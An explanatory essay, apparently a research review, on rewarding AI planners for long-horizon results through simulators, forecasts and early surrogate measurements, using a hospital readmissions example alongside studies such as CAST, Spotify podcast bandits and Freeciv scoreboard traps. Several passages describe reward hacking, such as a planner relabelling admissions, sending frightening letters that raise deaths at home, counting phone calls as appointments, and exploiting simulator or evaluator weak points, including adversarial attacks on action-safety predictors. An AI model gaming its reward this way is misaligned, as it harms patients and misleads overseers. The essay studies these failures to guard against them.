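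H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The horizon here is 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead the discounted rewards still matter. If each step is a month and ε is 1, which is the difference between the best and worst possible month, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Largest error in the simulator's monthly probabilities | Safe horizon |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 4.2 months |
| 5 percentage points | 5.5 months |
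| 1 percentage point | 11 months |
| 0.1 percentage points | 33 months |

For a one-year horizon, the simulator's monthly probabilities would have to be within about 0.8 percentage points of the truth in every situation the plan could lead to. It is hard to imagine a hospital simulator that accurate. The formula describes the worst case, so a cruder simulator may still rank most plans correctly, but nobody can guarantee it.

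Testing a simulator on typical plans won't show how accurate it is on plans that exploit its weak points. *False Prophets* (2026) examined language models that predict the effects of an AI agent's actions on a computer, so that a system can block harmful actions before they run. Earlier work had measured these models' average accuracy, but attackers who searched for weak points could cause wrong predictions up to 95% of the time for some categories of error. Training a planner against a simulator may also find weak points, even without a deliberate attack, because it involves trying many plans and keeping those that score well.

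As Farquhar and colleagues noted, a system at least can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out. If the hospital simulator has no admissions categories, no plan can gain from relabelling admissions. But if it also leaves out the time staff spend on forms, training will favour plans that overload nurses with paperwork.

### Correcting the simulator with real results

Several groups have recently tried to keep simulators accurate by comparing their predictions with what actually happens. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains a model to predict the result of an action and rewards it when the prediction is close in meaning to the actual result. This was less open to reward hacking than having another language model judge the predictions. Adding this training to ordinary rewards for success raised scores by 6.9 and 5.7 points on two tests of AI agents.

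*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a simulator to reward proposals for AI research. The simulator is a frozen language model that reads records of past experiments and predicts how well each new proposal will do. The researchers then run a few of the proposals with the highest predicted performance and add the results to the records. Testing these proposals is sensible because one that benefits from the simulator's mistakes is likely to rank near the top.

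The same paper describes a related method, WMRL, that rescales the simulator's predictions at every training step to fit some real results. The rescaling never changes the order of the predictions. If a hospital simulator gives the honest plan 65 and an unrealistic plan 90, the method might change these to 60 and 70 to fit some real scores, but the unrealistic plan would still score higher. Adding the real result to the simulator's records could reverse the order.

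*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a review of the field, argues that simulators need this kind of continual correction and should also report how uncertain they are. It warns that today's agents are poor at judging when to stop relying on a simulator and go back to the real environment. In AI research, that means running another experiment, but the hospital would have to carry out the plan and wait until month twelve. If it kept training the system in the meantime, the simulator could reward the same mistake all year.

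## How well can people and AI systems forecast the effects of a plan?

A forecast reward is only as accurate as the prediction behind it, which can come from a simulator, a hospital director or a betting market. AI systems now predict news events about as accurately as the best human forecasters. But judging a plan also takes two skills that forecasting contests barely test, so this accuracy is of limited help.

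In the hospital example, predicting an event means saying whether the readmission score will reach 70 by December. Predicting the effect of an intervention means saying how much higher the score will be if the hospital hires discharge nurses than if it doesn't. Evaluators also need to notice effects that nobody asked them about, such as more patients dying at home.

A forecaster can predict events well and still be unable to tell which of two plans is better. Suppose the hospital would score 62 with plan A and 58 with plan B. A forecaster who knows only that the hospital usually scores about 60 will predict 60 for both. Each prediction is off by only two points, but plans rewarded on these predictions would get the same reward.

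### Predicting events

ForecastBench is an ongoing contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose predictions in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate. Some of its questions come from templates applied to data such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest come from prediction websites and often concern one-off events.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would occur by chance about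 41% of the time. On questions from prediction websites, the system ranked slightly above the superforecasters.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a separate contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score against the professionals for each season. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

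| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still have an edge. Four of the ten beat every individual AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Pooling more AI forecasters doesn't always help. A team of all 274 systems scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten.

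There are two reasons to discount the ForecastBench result a little. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also reports that when GPT-4.5, an older model, could see betting prices for the events in question, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so it may have been copying the market. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the matter because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but the objection is fair. It matters more for a forecast reward than for a contest, because something like a hospital's new plan has no betting price to copy.

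Metaculus reduces this problem by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems, though a system may still find a market price for the same event elsewhere. Its results are therefore better evidence that AI systems can work out probabilities for themselves. However, the questions are still very different from those in hospital planning. A typical example from the spring, according to Metaculus, was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, which didn't require comparing deliveries under two different strategies.

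### Training a forecaster on questions the world has already answered

Developers can train a model to forecast by asking it about past events whose outcomes weren't in its training data. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B this way on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, business and the economy, and kept another 500 for testing. They generated the questions from news articles. For each question, Qwen3-32B saw only articles from before a cutoff date, and a second model with access to later news determined what had happened. All the events came after Qwen3-32B's original training data ended, so it couldn't have memorized the answers.

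The reward was the log score:

y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. If the true chance is q, the expected reward is

q × log(p) + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q, so the model does best by reporting the true chance, q.

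The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. The worst possible Brier penalty is 1, four times the penalty for answering 50%. The log penalty has no upper limit, so Turtel and colleagues kept all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999. This made the worst possible reward about −6.9, ten times as bad as the −0.69 for answering 50%.

The model answered each question four times, and training favoured the answers that earned more than the average of the four. If the event happened, four answers might compare like this:

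| Probability given | Reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.06 |
| 0.7 | −0.36 | +0.09 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | +0.22 |

If the true chance was 0.6, training has just pushed the model towards an overconfident forecast of 0.8. In four out of ten similar cases the event won't happen, and training will push the forecast down. The model learns good probabilities only because these pushes balance out over many questions.

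On 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, training reduced the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. Before training, the model was barely better than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25. A forecaster who was about 77% sure of every answer, and right 77% of the time, would score the same as the trained model. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 without this training.

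Turtel and colleagues work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of training, but they released the model and the data, so other people can check the result. It's less clear whether the method would work for hospital plans. Their events resolved within days or weeks, and they could collect thousands of them from seven months of news. If 100 hospitals each tried one plan a year, they would need about 51 years to produce 5,120 results. Old records could supply some of these, but they don't show what would have happened under the plans a hospital turned down.

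### Predicting what an intervention will do

A conditional forecast predicts what people will observe if they adopt a given plan. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what conditional questions meant. AI forecasting has improved a great deal since then, so the result may be out of date. The experts Alexander consulted still thought AI systems were worse at conditional forecasting than the top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess how they compared with an average smart person. The institute is working on new tests, including one that uses the strategy game Freeciv because researchers can reload a saved game and change a single decision.

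AI research can provide evidence faster than hospitals do, because each experiment is a small plan whose result can arrive within hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight research tasks, in areas such as choosing training data for a language model. Each expert or model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same separate AI system wrote the code for all of them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip and was scored on a test that the expert or model never saw.

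Jaffe and Sherburn measure skill with a multiplier, which is the computing time an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. If an expert takes 40 hours and a model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' attempts.

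These scores come from real results, so a model couldn't succeed just by sounding sensible. But they don't isolate the ability to forecast. The model sees the result of each experiment and can change direction, so one with mediocre predictions could do well if it noticed its mistakes quickly. That skill would help less in hospital planning, where a planner would get to run only one experiment a year. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with fast feedback, and they list this as a reason their results might overstate progress.

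*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement without feedback, but scored it against expert opinion instead of results. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt confident and rated one proposal at least two points above the other.

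Other researchers' ratings favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen answers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is only just distinguishable from chance. None of the other models tested did clearly better than guessing.

The test never compares the proposals with what the research went on to find, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might have been right about which project would succeed. The evidence is therefore not enough to conclude that AI models can run good experiments but can't recognise a good proposal.

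The researchers' disagreements should also worry anyone who plans to use a forecast reward. They agreed only 53% of the time before any discussion or selection of confident judgements. Many of these comparisons were probably between proposals of similar quality. But if a hospital's evaluators agreed no more often than that, a plan's reward would depend mostly on who read it. Discussion seems to help, since agreement reached 68% for judgements that researchers still felt strongly about afterwards.

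Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. A hospital could deal with this as they did, by showing the model each pair in both orders and averaging the results. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on proposals written for the same question rose by 17 points, but with only 18 pairs, that is about three more correct answers. Still, a planner trained on such a judge might learn to repeat the hospital's brief instead of improving the plan.

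*TastyBench* scored judgement another way, by asking models which of two AI papers would gather citations faster. The models did quite badly. Citations are a real outcome, but they depend on fashion and fame as well as merit, and *TastyBench* says that citation speed is probably a flawed measure.

### How quickly does accuracy fade?

Nearly all this evidence covers forecasts of weeks or months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the contest's resolved questions lean towards the shortest horizons. A young contest can't avoid this, because nobody can score a five-year forecast until five years have passed. Today's AI systems have no five-year record, and developers will have replaced them by the time they have one.

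Human forecasters have longer records. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions about world politics in the 1980s and found that their accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted around five years ahead. A hospital's readmissions may well be steadier than world politics.

Forecasts become less accurate over longer periods partly because small errors multiply. Suppose a plan works only if twelve steps succeed in turn, one each month, and each has a 90% chance. The plan has a 28% chance of success. An evaluator who puts each step's chance at 95% is off by only five percentage points per step but will give the plan a 54% chance, nearly double the true figure.

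Forecasting is harder when outcomes depend on long chains of events or on changes that past data don't cover. Long-horizon plans often involve both, because people usually make such plans to change how things work. A longer time span doesn't always make forecasting harder, though. A hospital's total readmissions for a year are easier to predict than next Tuesday's, because good and bad days average out.

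Forecasts about AI show how badly past data can mislead. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. As one example, he cites their forecast from the summer of 2026, which gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But if the errors go in the same direction year after year, the forecasters share a bias, and averaging more of their forecasts won't remove it.

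### Effects that nobody asked about

Even a perfect forecast covers only the quantity forecasters were asked to predict. In the earlier example, discharge letters frighten patients into staying at home. Forecasters could predict the readmission score exactly without predicting that the letters would have this effect.

| Plan | Forecast score | Recorded score | Deaths at home per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
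| Honest plan | 65 | 65 | 6 |
| Frightening letters | 75 | 75 | 9 |

The forecasts are perfectly accurate, and a reward based on them is ten points higher for the letters. Paying the forecasters with a proper scoring rule doesn't help, because the payment depends only on the forecast and the readmission score. A forecaster earns nothing extra for spending a day working out that the letters will kill people.

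The hospital could add a question about deaths at home, but somebody has to think of that question. A plan might also send patients to a different hospital, where their return wouldn't count, or drive experienced nurses to resign in the second year. In ForecastBench and the Metaculus contest, the organisers supply every question, so a high score doesn't measure whether a forecaster would have thought of the questions.

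This skill is hard to test. The hospital could ask evaluators what else a plan will change, wait a year, and count how many of the important side effects they predicted. But it could only count the side effects that somebody eventually found, and evaluators could score well by listing hundreds of unlikely ones. Many side effects are also hard to see in the data. By the formula that earlier gave 1,560 hospitals per plan, the designers would need to follow about 13,000 patients per plan to reliably detect a rise from six to nine deaths per 1,000, so a single hospital might miss the extra deaths even if it looked for them.

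An evaluator who judges the whole plan, instead of predicting one number, can notice effects that nobody asked about. A doctor who reads the letters might immediately think of a frightened patient with chest pains, even if the question wasn't about deaths. But hospitals can't easily check such judgements for accuracy, so a cautious hospital would probably want both these broad, mostly untested forecasts and narrow, tested ones.

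### When the planner is more able than the forecaster

Researchers haven't measured forecast accuracy in the case that matters most for future AI, where a system writes plans that its evaluators couldn't have written. Forecasting contests take their questions from templates, websites and news stories, and the outcomes being forecast, such as Tesla's delivery figures, don't change to exploit forecasters' optimism. A planner trained on a forecast reward, however, gains whenever its evaluators are too optimistic, and it can change its plans to make them overoptimistic more often.

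Accuracy would suffer even if the planner never tried to mislead anyone. Suppose it submits 50 plans that would all score 60. The evaluators' forecasts are right on average, but each has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 50 forecasts will then average about 82, which is 22 points too high. With 1,000 plans, the highest forecast will average about 32 points too high. Training also searches through many plans and favours those with high forecasts, so a forecaster can be much less accurate on the plans that training produces than its record on ordinary questions suggests.

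A more able planner could do worse damage by finding the subjects on which its evaluators make the largest errors.

TASTE comes fairly close to this situation, because people judged proposals that an AI model had written. But the model hadn't been trained on those people's approval, and nobody compared their judgements with results. TasteVal suggests that the situation already exists in parts of AI research. If its experts had to approve Opus 5.5's experiments in advance, they would be judging a planner that needs less than half as much computing time as they do.

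Researchers could measure the problem with tasks like those in TasteVal. They could train a strong model to write plans that get high forecasts from a weaker one, carry out some of the plans, and record whether the forecasts become less accurate as training goes on. The experiment would be practical because the results would arrive within hours. The researchers could also spot a growing error and stop the training the same day, while a hospital would not discover the same problem until month twelve.

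## Can early measurements stand in for the final result?

Thirty days after adopting a plan, a hospital can count how many patients attended their follow-up appointments, and after 90 days it can count early readmissions. Rewarding the system for these figures shortens the wait and replaces some of the guesswork with observation. However, a plan can look good at 30 days and bad at twelve months, and training on the 30-day figures rewards the system for finding such plans.

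### Paying in instalments

The simplest staged reward splits the total in advance. The hospital might base 20% of the reward on attendance at 30 days, 30% on readmissions at 90 days, and the remaining 50% on the final score. A plan then keeps the reward from the early stages even if it fails later.

Another version pays for changes in the estimated final score. Suppose the hospital expects a score of 60 on day one and revises that estimate as figures arrive:

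| Date | Estimated final score | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 60 | none |
| Day 30, after good attendance | 70 | +10 |
| Day 90, after disappointing readmissions | 66 | −4 |
| Month 12, when the actual score is 58 | 58 | −8 |

The payments add up to −2, the difference between the actual score and the first estimate. If V₀, V₃₀ and V₉₀ are the three estimates and Y is the final score, then

(V₃₀ − V₀) + (V₉₀ − V₃₀) + (Y − V₉₀) = Y − V₀

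The intermediate estimates cancel out, so a plan that only looks promising at first gains no reward overall. But if developers update the system at day 30, it learns from the +10 for months before the corrections arrive. A staged reward is therefore only as good as its early estimates. It also doesn't fix a corrupted final score, so the system would still be rewarded for relabelling patients.

### When is an early measurement a valid substitute?

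Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades, because a trial that waits for deaths can take many years. They call an early measurement that replaces the final result a surrogate. Many of them chose surrogates that correlated well with the final result. The statistician Ross Prentice set a stricter standard. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurements, knowing the treatment as well should tell them nothing more about the final result. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the final result, the condition is

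P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

The surrogate must also help predict the final result, or it would be useless.

For a surrogate to be valid, the treatment must affect the final result only through the surrogate. Suppose 80% of patients attend follow-up appointments in each of two groups of hospitals, but only one group has hired discharge nurses. If attendance is a valid surrogate, both groups should average the same final score. If the hospitals with nurses average 65 and the others 60, the nurses must be helping in some way that attendance doesn't capture, perhaps by phoning patients in month six. A reward based on attendance would undervalue the nurses.

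The condition is hard to meet even with a sensible surrogate. Prentice considered using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer in place of deaths to evaluate screening programmes. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough to include nearly every cancer likely to kill, but strict enough that screened and unscreened women with that diagnosis were equally likely to die. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

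Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Smoking records might be a good surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking lessons, but they would be useless in a trial of a drug that prevents cancer directly. This is a serious problem for AI planners, which are meant to produce plans that nobody has compared before.

### Heart drugs that passed the early test

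The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic example of a surrogate that failed. Patients with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable to give them drugs that suppress those beats. The trial began in 1987 to test whether this saved lives. The researchers first checked whether a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats. They then randomly assigned only the patients for whom it worked to receive either the drug or a placebo.

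NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The treatment was meant to prevent deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, but these killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a second trial, of another drug, also ended early because of excess deaths, even though that drug suppressed the extra beats too.

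An AI system rewarded based on 30-day heart recordings would have learned to prescribe these drugs. More recordings would have reinforced this behavior, because the drugs did suppress the beats. The drugs also affected the risk of death in some other way, which the researchers couldn't explain at the time.

The trial doesn't show that flecainide is dangerous for everyone. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* points out that the patients were at unusually high risk and argues that doctors have applied the result too broadly.

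### Combining several early measurements

One measurement rarely captures everything a plan does, so researchers often combine several. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, do this by using old data to predict the final result. Their method has three steps:

1. Find past cases that have both early measurements and a final result, and use them to learn how one predicts the other.
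2. Use the early measurements from the new experiment to predict a final result for each case. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average index without the new plan from the average index with it.

Suppose that in past hospital records, each extra percentage point of attendance goes with 0.4 points on the final score, and each extra percentage point of patients who collect their prescriptions goes with 0.2 points. If a new plan raises attendance by ten percentage points and prescription collection by five, its estimated effect is

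0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 points

The estimate is right if three conditions hold. The hospitals with and without the plan must be comparable at the start, which random assignment ensures. The early measurements must together meet Prentice's condition. The link between early measurements and final results must be the same in the new hospitals as in the old records.

Using more measurements can make Prentice's condition more plausible. In one of Athey and colleagues' examples, a company uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. The prediction is based on data from informative advertisements, which people click because they want the product. If the company then tries clickbait, clicks go up but purchases don't, so the prediction is too high. Including the time people spend on the company's website should reduce this error, because people who clicked by mistake soon leave.

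Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s that had tracked people for nine years. In Riverside, 4,405 people were eligible for the programme and 1,040 were in a control group. The programme raised the average quarterly employment rate there by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The researchers hid Riverside's later results, learned the link between early and later results from 13,725 people in three other places, and tried to estimate the 6.4-point effect from Riverside's early data.

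| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With a year and a half of data, the index was within 0.3 points of the nine-year effect. Assuming that the early effect would last gave nearly double the true figure, because much of the benefit faded. Technology companies use similar shortcuts. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes the "autosurrogate", which estimates the long-run effect on a measurement from the short-run effect on that same measurement, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor.

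The index can also give a more precise estimate than the final results do, because it leaves out chance events that happen after the early measurements. In Riverside, the standard error was 0.6 points with six quarters of data, compared with 1.2 for the full experiment.

The result is encouraging, but Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year result. With two quarters, the index gave 3.3 points, about half the true effect. The link between early records and later employment also differed somewhat between places. Later employment was about one percentage point lower for people in Riverside than for people elsewhere with the same early records, a difference too large to put down to chance.

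Without Prentice's condition, the same six quarters of data would be consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Nobody can check that condition from the early data alone, so Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-run results in earlier studies.

An index can also mislead when a hidden cause affects both the early measurement and the final result. Conscientious patients may both keep their appointments and take their medicine, so attendance predicts fewer readmissions even if the appointments do little. A plan that pays for taxis would then raise attendance but prevent few readmissions. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this kind of hidden cause makes surrogates overestimate long-run effects. In the worst case, the early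 measurement improves while the final result gets worse, as happened in CAST.

### Updating the estimate as results arrive

An index computed at day 30 leaves out everything that happens afterward. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) describe a method that keeps revising its estimate. They developed it for Spotify, which wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to two months later. While the company waited 60 days for that result, it knew almost nothing about new shows.

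The researchers use the term "progressive feedback" for the partial results that arrive along the way. They first train their model on complete 60-day records of older shows, and it learns how listening on each day relates to listening on every other day. For a new show, the model starts with a broad estimate based on those records. Each day's listening figures then shift the estimate and make it more certain.

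The same arithmetic works for a hospital. Suppose past plans averaged 70% attendance and a final score of 60, both with a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between the two was 0.5. If a new plan reaches 80% attendance, its estimated score becomes

60 + 0.5 × 10 = 65

The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of

10 × √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 8.7

Attendance has therefore moved the estimate by five points but removed little of the uncertainty. If the 90-day readmission figures have a correlation of 0.9 with the final score, they will reduce the standard deviation to 4.4 or less. Tracking this uncertainty stops the system from abandoning a plan, or committing to it, after one unusual month.

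The method chooses among shows by drawing one plausible value for each from its current beliefs and recommending the show with the highest draw. Shows it is uncertain about sometimes get a high draw, so it keeps trying them until it knows more. Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulations built from real listening records for 200 shows. A version that waited for complete results learned nothing useful for 60 days. Another version that judged each show by whether listeners came back on the second day kept making poor choices however long it ran. The version using progressive feedback did almost as well as a hypothetical system that could see all 60 days at once.

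This depended on what the model had learned from the older shows. When the researchers replaced that knowledge with an uninformative starting guess, progressive feedback worked about as badly as waiting for the final result.

Spotify then ran a two-month test on hundreds of millions of users. One group got recommendations based only on complete 60-day records, and the other got recommendations that also used partial ones. Both groups saw recently released shows about equally often, but each appearance of such a show led to over 50% more listening in the following 60 days in the second group. Across all shows, that group's listening time was a little over 10% higher. The second group tried slightly fewer new shows per recommendation, so a company that looked only at that early measurement would have concluded that the change was a mistake.

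*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found something similar for revenue. After the first month, a surrogate index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whatever maximised revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

These successes come from businesses with huge numbers of past cases. Spotify's dataset, for example, contained 8.77 million listening records. A new podcast also tends to resemble older podcasts more than a new hospital plan resembles older hospital plans.

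### When the higher score leads to the worse outcome

Researchers can use games to measure how often early figures mislead. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of positions from eight strategy games. They looked for pairs in which the position with the higher current score led to the worse final outcome, and called these pairs scoreboard traps.

| Game | Share of pairs that were traps |
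|---|---|
| Backgammon | 8% |
| Catan | 14% |
| Chess | 16% |
| Hearts | 18% |
| Freeciv | 26% |
| 2048 | 31% |
| Go, on a small board | 39% |
| Othello | 68% |

Othello had the highest rate because its visible score counted discs, and a player with many discs midway through the game often loses them later. In chess, the score was the value of the pieces on the board.

Most of the study concerns the empire-building game Freeciv, where a player who spends heavily on growth may trail on score for a while and finish ahead. Traps made up 55% of pairs in the first tenth of the game and 8% in the last. They were also more common in longer games. In a small sample, the correlation between current and final scores averaged 0.81 in 60-turn games and 0.12 in 80-turn games.

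Liu and colleagues measured where a position leads by saving the game, having the built-in computer players finish it, usually eight times, and averaging the final scores. They showed pairs of positions to six existing language models and asked which would turn out better. The models chose correctly on only 26% to 34% of traps, worse than a coin toss, but on 77% to 82% of other pairs. A judge that mostly picks the position with the higher current score would produce this pattern. Warning the models that the score could mislead raised the accuracy of the five most advanced ones on traps to only 32% to 38%.

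The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,800 pairs labelled with the replayed results. In games it hadn't seen, this judge ranked 77.5% of traps and 87.8% of other pairs correctly. It still ranked 68.7% of traps correctly when the researchers hid every score, so it had learned to use other information, such as cities, technologies and units. Under different game rules, its accuracy on traps fell to 59.2%.

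The labels mattered more than the size of the model. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained two copies of the small model on the same 3,592 pairs. The copy trained on replayed results got 61.0% of traps right, compared with 39.1% for the copy trained on the opinions of GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model. Similarly, a hospital that trains its evaluator on expert opinions about 30-day figures could pass on the experts' mistakes. Completed plans would reveal some of those mistakes.

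### Turning the judge into a reward

The judge only picks the better of two positions, but training requires a number. Liu and colleagues got one by comparing the current position with four reference positions from around the same turn, whose final scores they already knew. If those scores were 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the judge gave the current position an average 50% chance of beating them, its estimated final score would be 25, halfway up the list.

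A decision then earns reward when it raises this estimate, as in the hospital's second payment scheme. If Φₜ is the estimate before decision t, T is the last decision and R is the actual final score, the credit for decision t is

(Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ) + λ(Φₜ₊₂ − Φₜ₊₁) + … + λᵀ⁻ᵗ(R − Φ_T)

When λ is 1, the estimates cancel and leave R − Φₜ. The researchers set λ to 0.9, so later changes count for less. A correction 20 decisions later has only about 12% of its full weight. This gives the system clearer feedback on each decision, but errors in the judge's early estimates don't fully cancel.

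They used this reward to train a language model, Qwen3-8B, to play against three of the built-in computer players. Training started near the end of the game and moved back towards the beginning in four phases. For comparison, they trained some copies on the final score alone and others on the current scoreboard. The table shows how many points each phase added to the final score in 45 unseen games, averaged over three training runs.

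| Turns left at the start of the phase | Final score only | Scoreboard | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | 2.72 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 7.11 | 3.68 | 3.61 |
| 80 | 5.04 | 0.83 | 8.94 |
| 120 | 2.87 | 4.87 | 2.77 |

The judge helped most with 80 turns left, when traps were still common and its ratings already separated good positions from bad ones. Its gain at that point was 77% larger than that of the next best reward. With 20 turns left, the scoreboard nearly matched the final score, so a judge could add little.

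Early in a full game, however, the judge predicted final scores less well than the scoreboard did. Between turns 10 and 29, the rank correlation between its estimates and the final scores was only about 0.1, compared with 0.35 for the scoreboard. The researchers therefore built hybrid rewards that began with either the scoreboard or the final score and moved gradually to the judge around turn 35. These hybrids gained 5.21 and 5.15 points over the full game, the largest gains of any reward. The order of the signals mattered, since starting with the judge and moving to the final score gained only 1.76 points.

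The hybrids' advantage is smaller than it first appears. The scoreboard reward gained 4.87, and the results varied by several points between training runs. The hybrids also started the last phase from a copy that the judge had trained, while the scoreboard and final-score copies continued from their own earlier training. What counts in the end is how well the finished systems play, and here they were almost tied:

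| Reward | Average final score | Games in which the system's player was eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 23.21 | 4.2% |
| Scoreboard | 23.29 | 3.5% |
| Judge | 21.30 | 9.7% |
| Scoreboard, then judge | 22.37 | 6.0% |
| Final score, then judge | 23.35 | 4.0% |

All of them easily beat the untrained model, which scored 7.38. The study is strong evidence that current scores mislead and that a model can learn to recognize when they do. It is much weaker evidence that rewarding a system this way produces a better player over a whole game. One possible reason is that the current score ranked positions from the system's own full-length games better than the judge did at every stage. The judge's mistakes on other positions may have outweighed its accuracy on traps.

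### What a game offers that a hospital doesn't

In Freeciv, researchers can save a position, try a decision, see how the game ends, and go back to try a different one. Every comparison starts from the same cities and opponents, so the difference in results comes from the decision and from luck, and replaying each decision many times averages out the luck.

A hospital can't return to January to try another plan, and it couldn't collect as many results as Liu and colleagues did. They had replayed results for at least 2,900 positions, which at eight replays each comes to at least 23,200 finished games. If all of the roughly 6,000 American hospitals tried one plan a year, they would need about four years to collect that many results. A simulator could produce as many futures as the hospital wanted, but with the errors described earlier, whereas a replayed game runs on the real rules.

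Even in Freeciv, the replays measure a position's value imperfectly, because they show how it turns out when the built-in players finish the game. A better player might get more out of a position that the built-in players would waste.

### How training breaks the link

Past records can show that attendance predicts the final score, but only for plans that nobody designed to raise attendance at any cost. Once attendance earns reward, the system looks for new ways to raise it, and Prentice's condition may not hold for those. Suppose the system recommends counting a two-minute phone call as a follow-up appointment. An index that learned from older plans would give these predictions:

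| Plan | Attendance | Predicted score | Actual score at month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 70% | 60 | 60 |
| Honest plan | 80% | 65 | 65 |
| Phone-call plan | 90% | 70 | 60 |

The index was accurate until the system started optimising it, and training now favours the phone calls.

Training also magnifies the effect of small errors in the link between early measurements and the final result. Athey and colleagues show that a difference between the old link and the new one causes little error if a plan barely changes the early measurements. Suppose each extra percentage point of attendance added 0.5 points to the final result in the old records but adds only 0.3 under new plans. A plan that raises attendance by 5 percentage points then looks one point better than it is, and a plan that raises it by 20 looks four points better. Training favours the plans that raise attendance most, which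 are also the most overestimated.

The main remedy is to re-estimate the link between early measurements and final results from completed cases. At month twelve, the hospital can add the phone-call plans to its records and fit the prediction again. If it gives the three plans in the table equal weight, the best straight line is flat and predicts a score of about 62 for each. The phone-call plan and the honest plan then get the same reward. To tell them apart, the hospital needs another early measurement, such as how many appointments lasted at least ten minutes, but the system may then find a way to raise that figure too.

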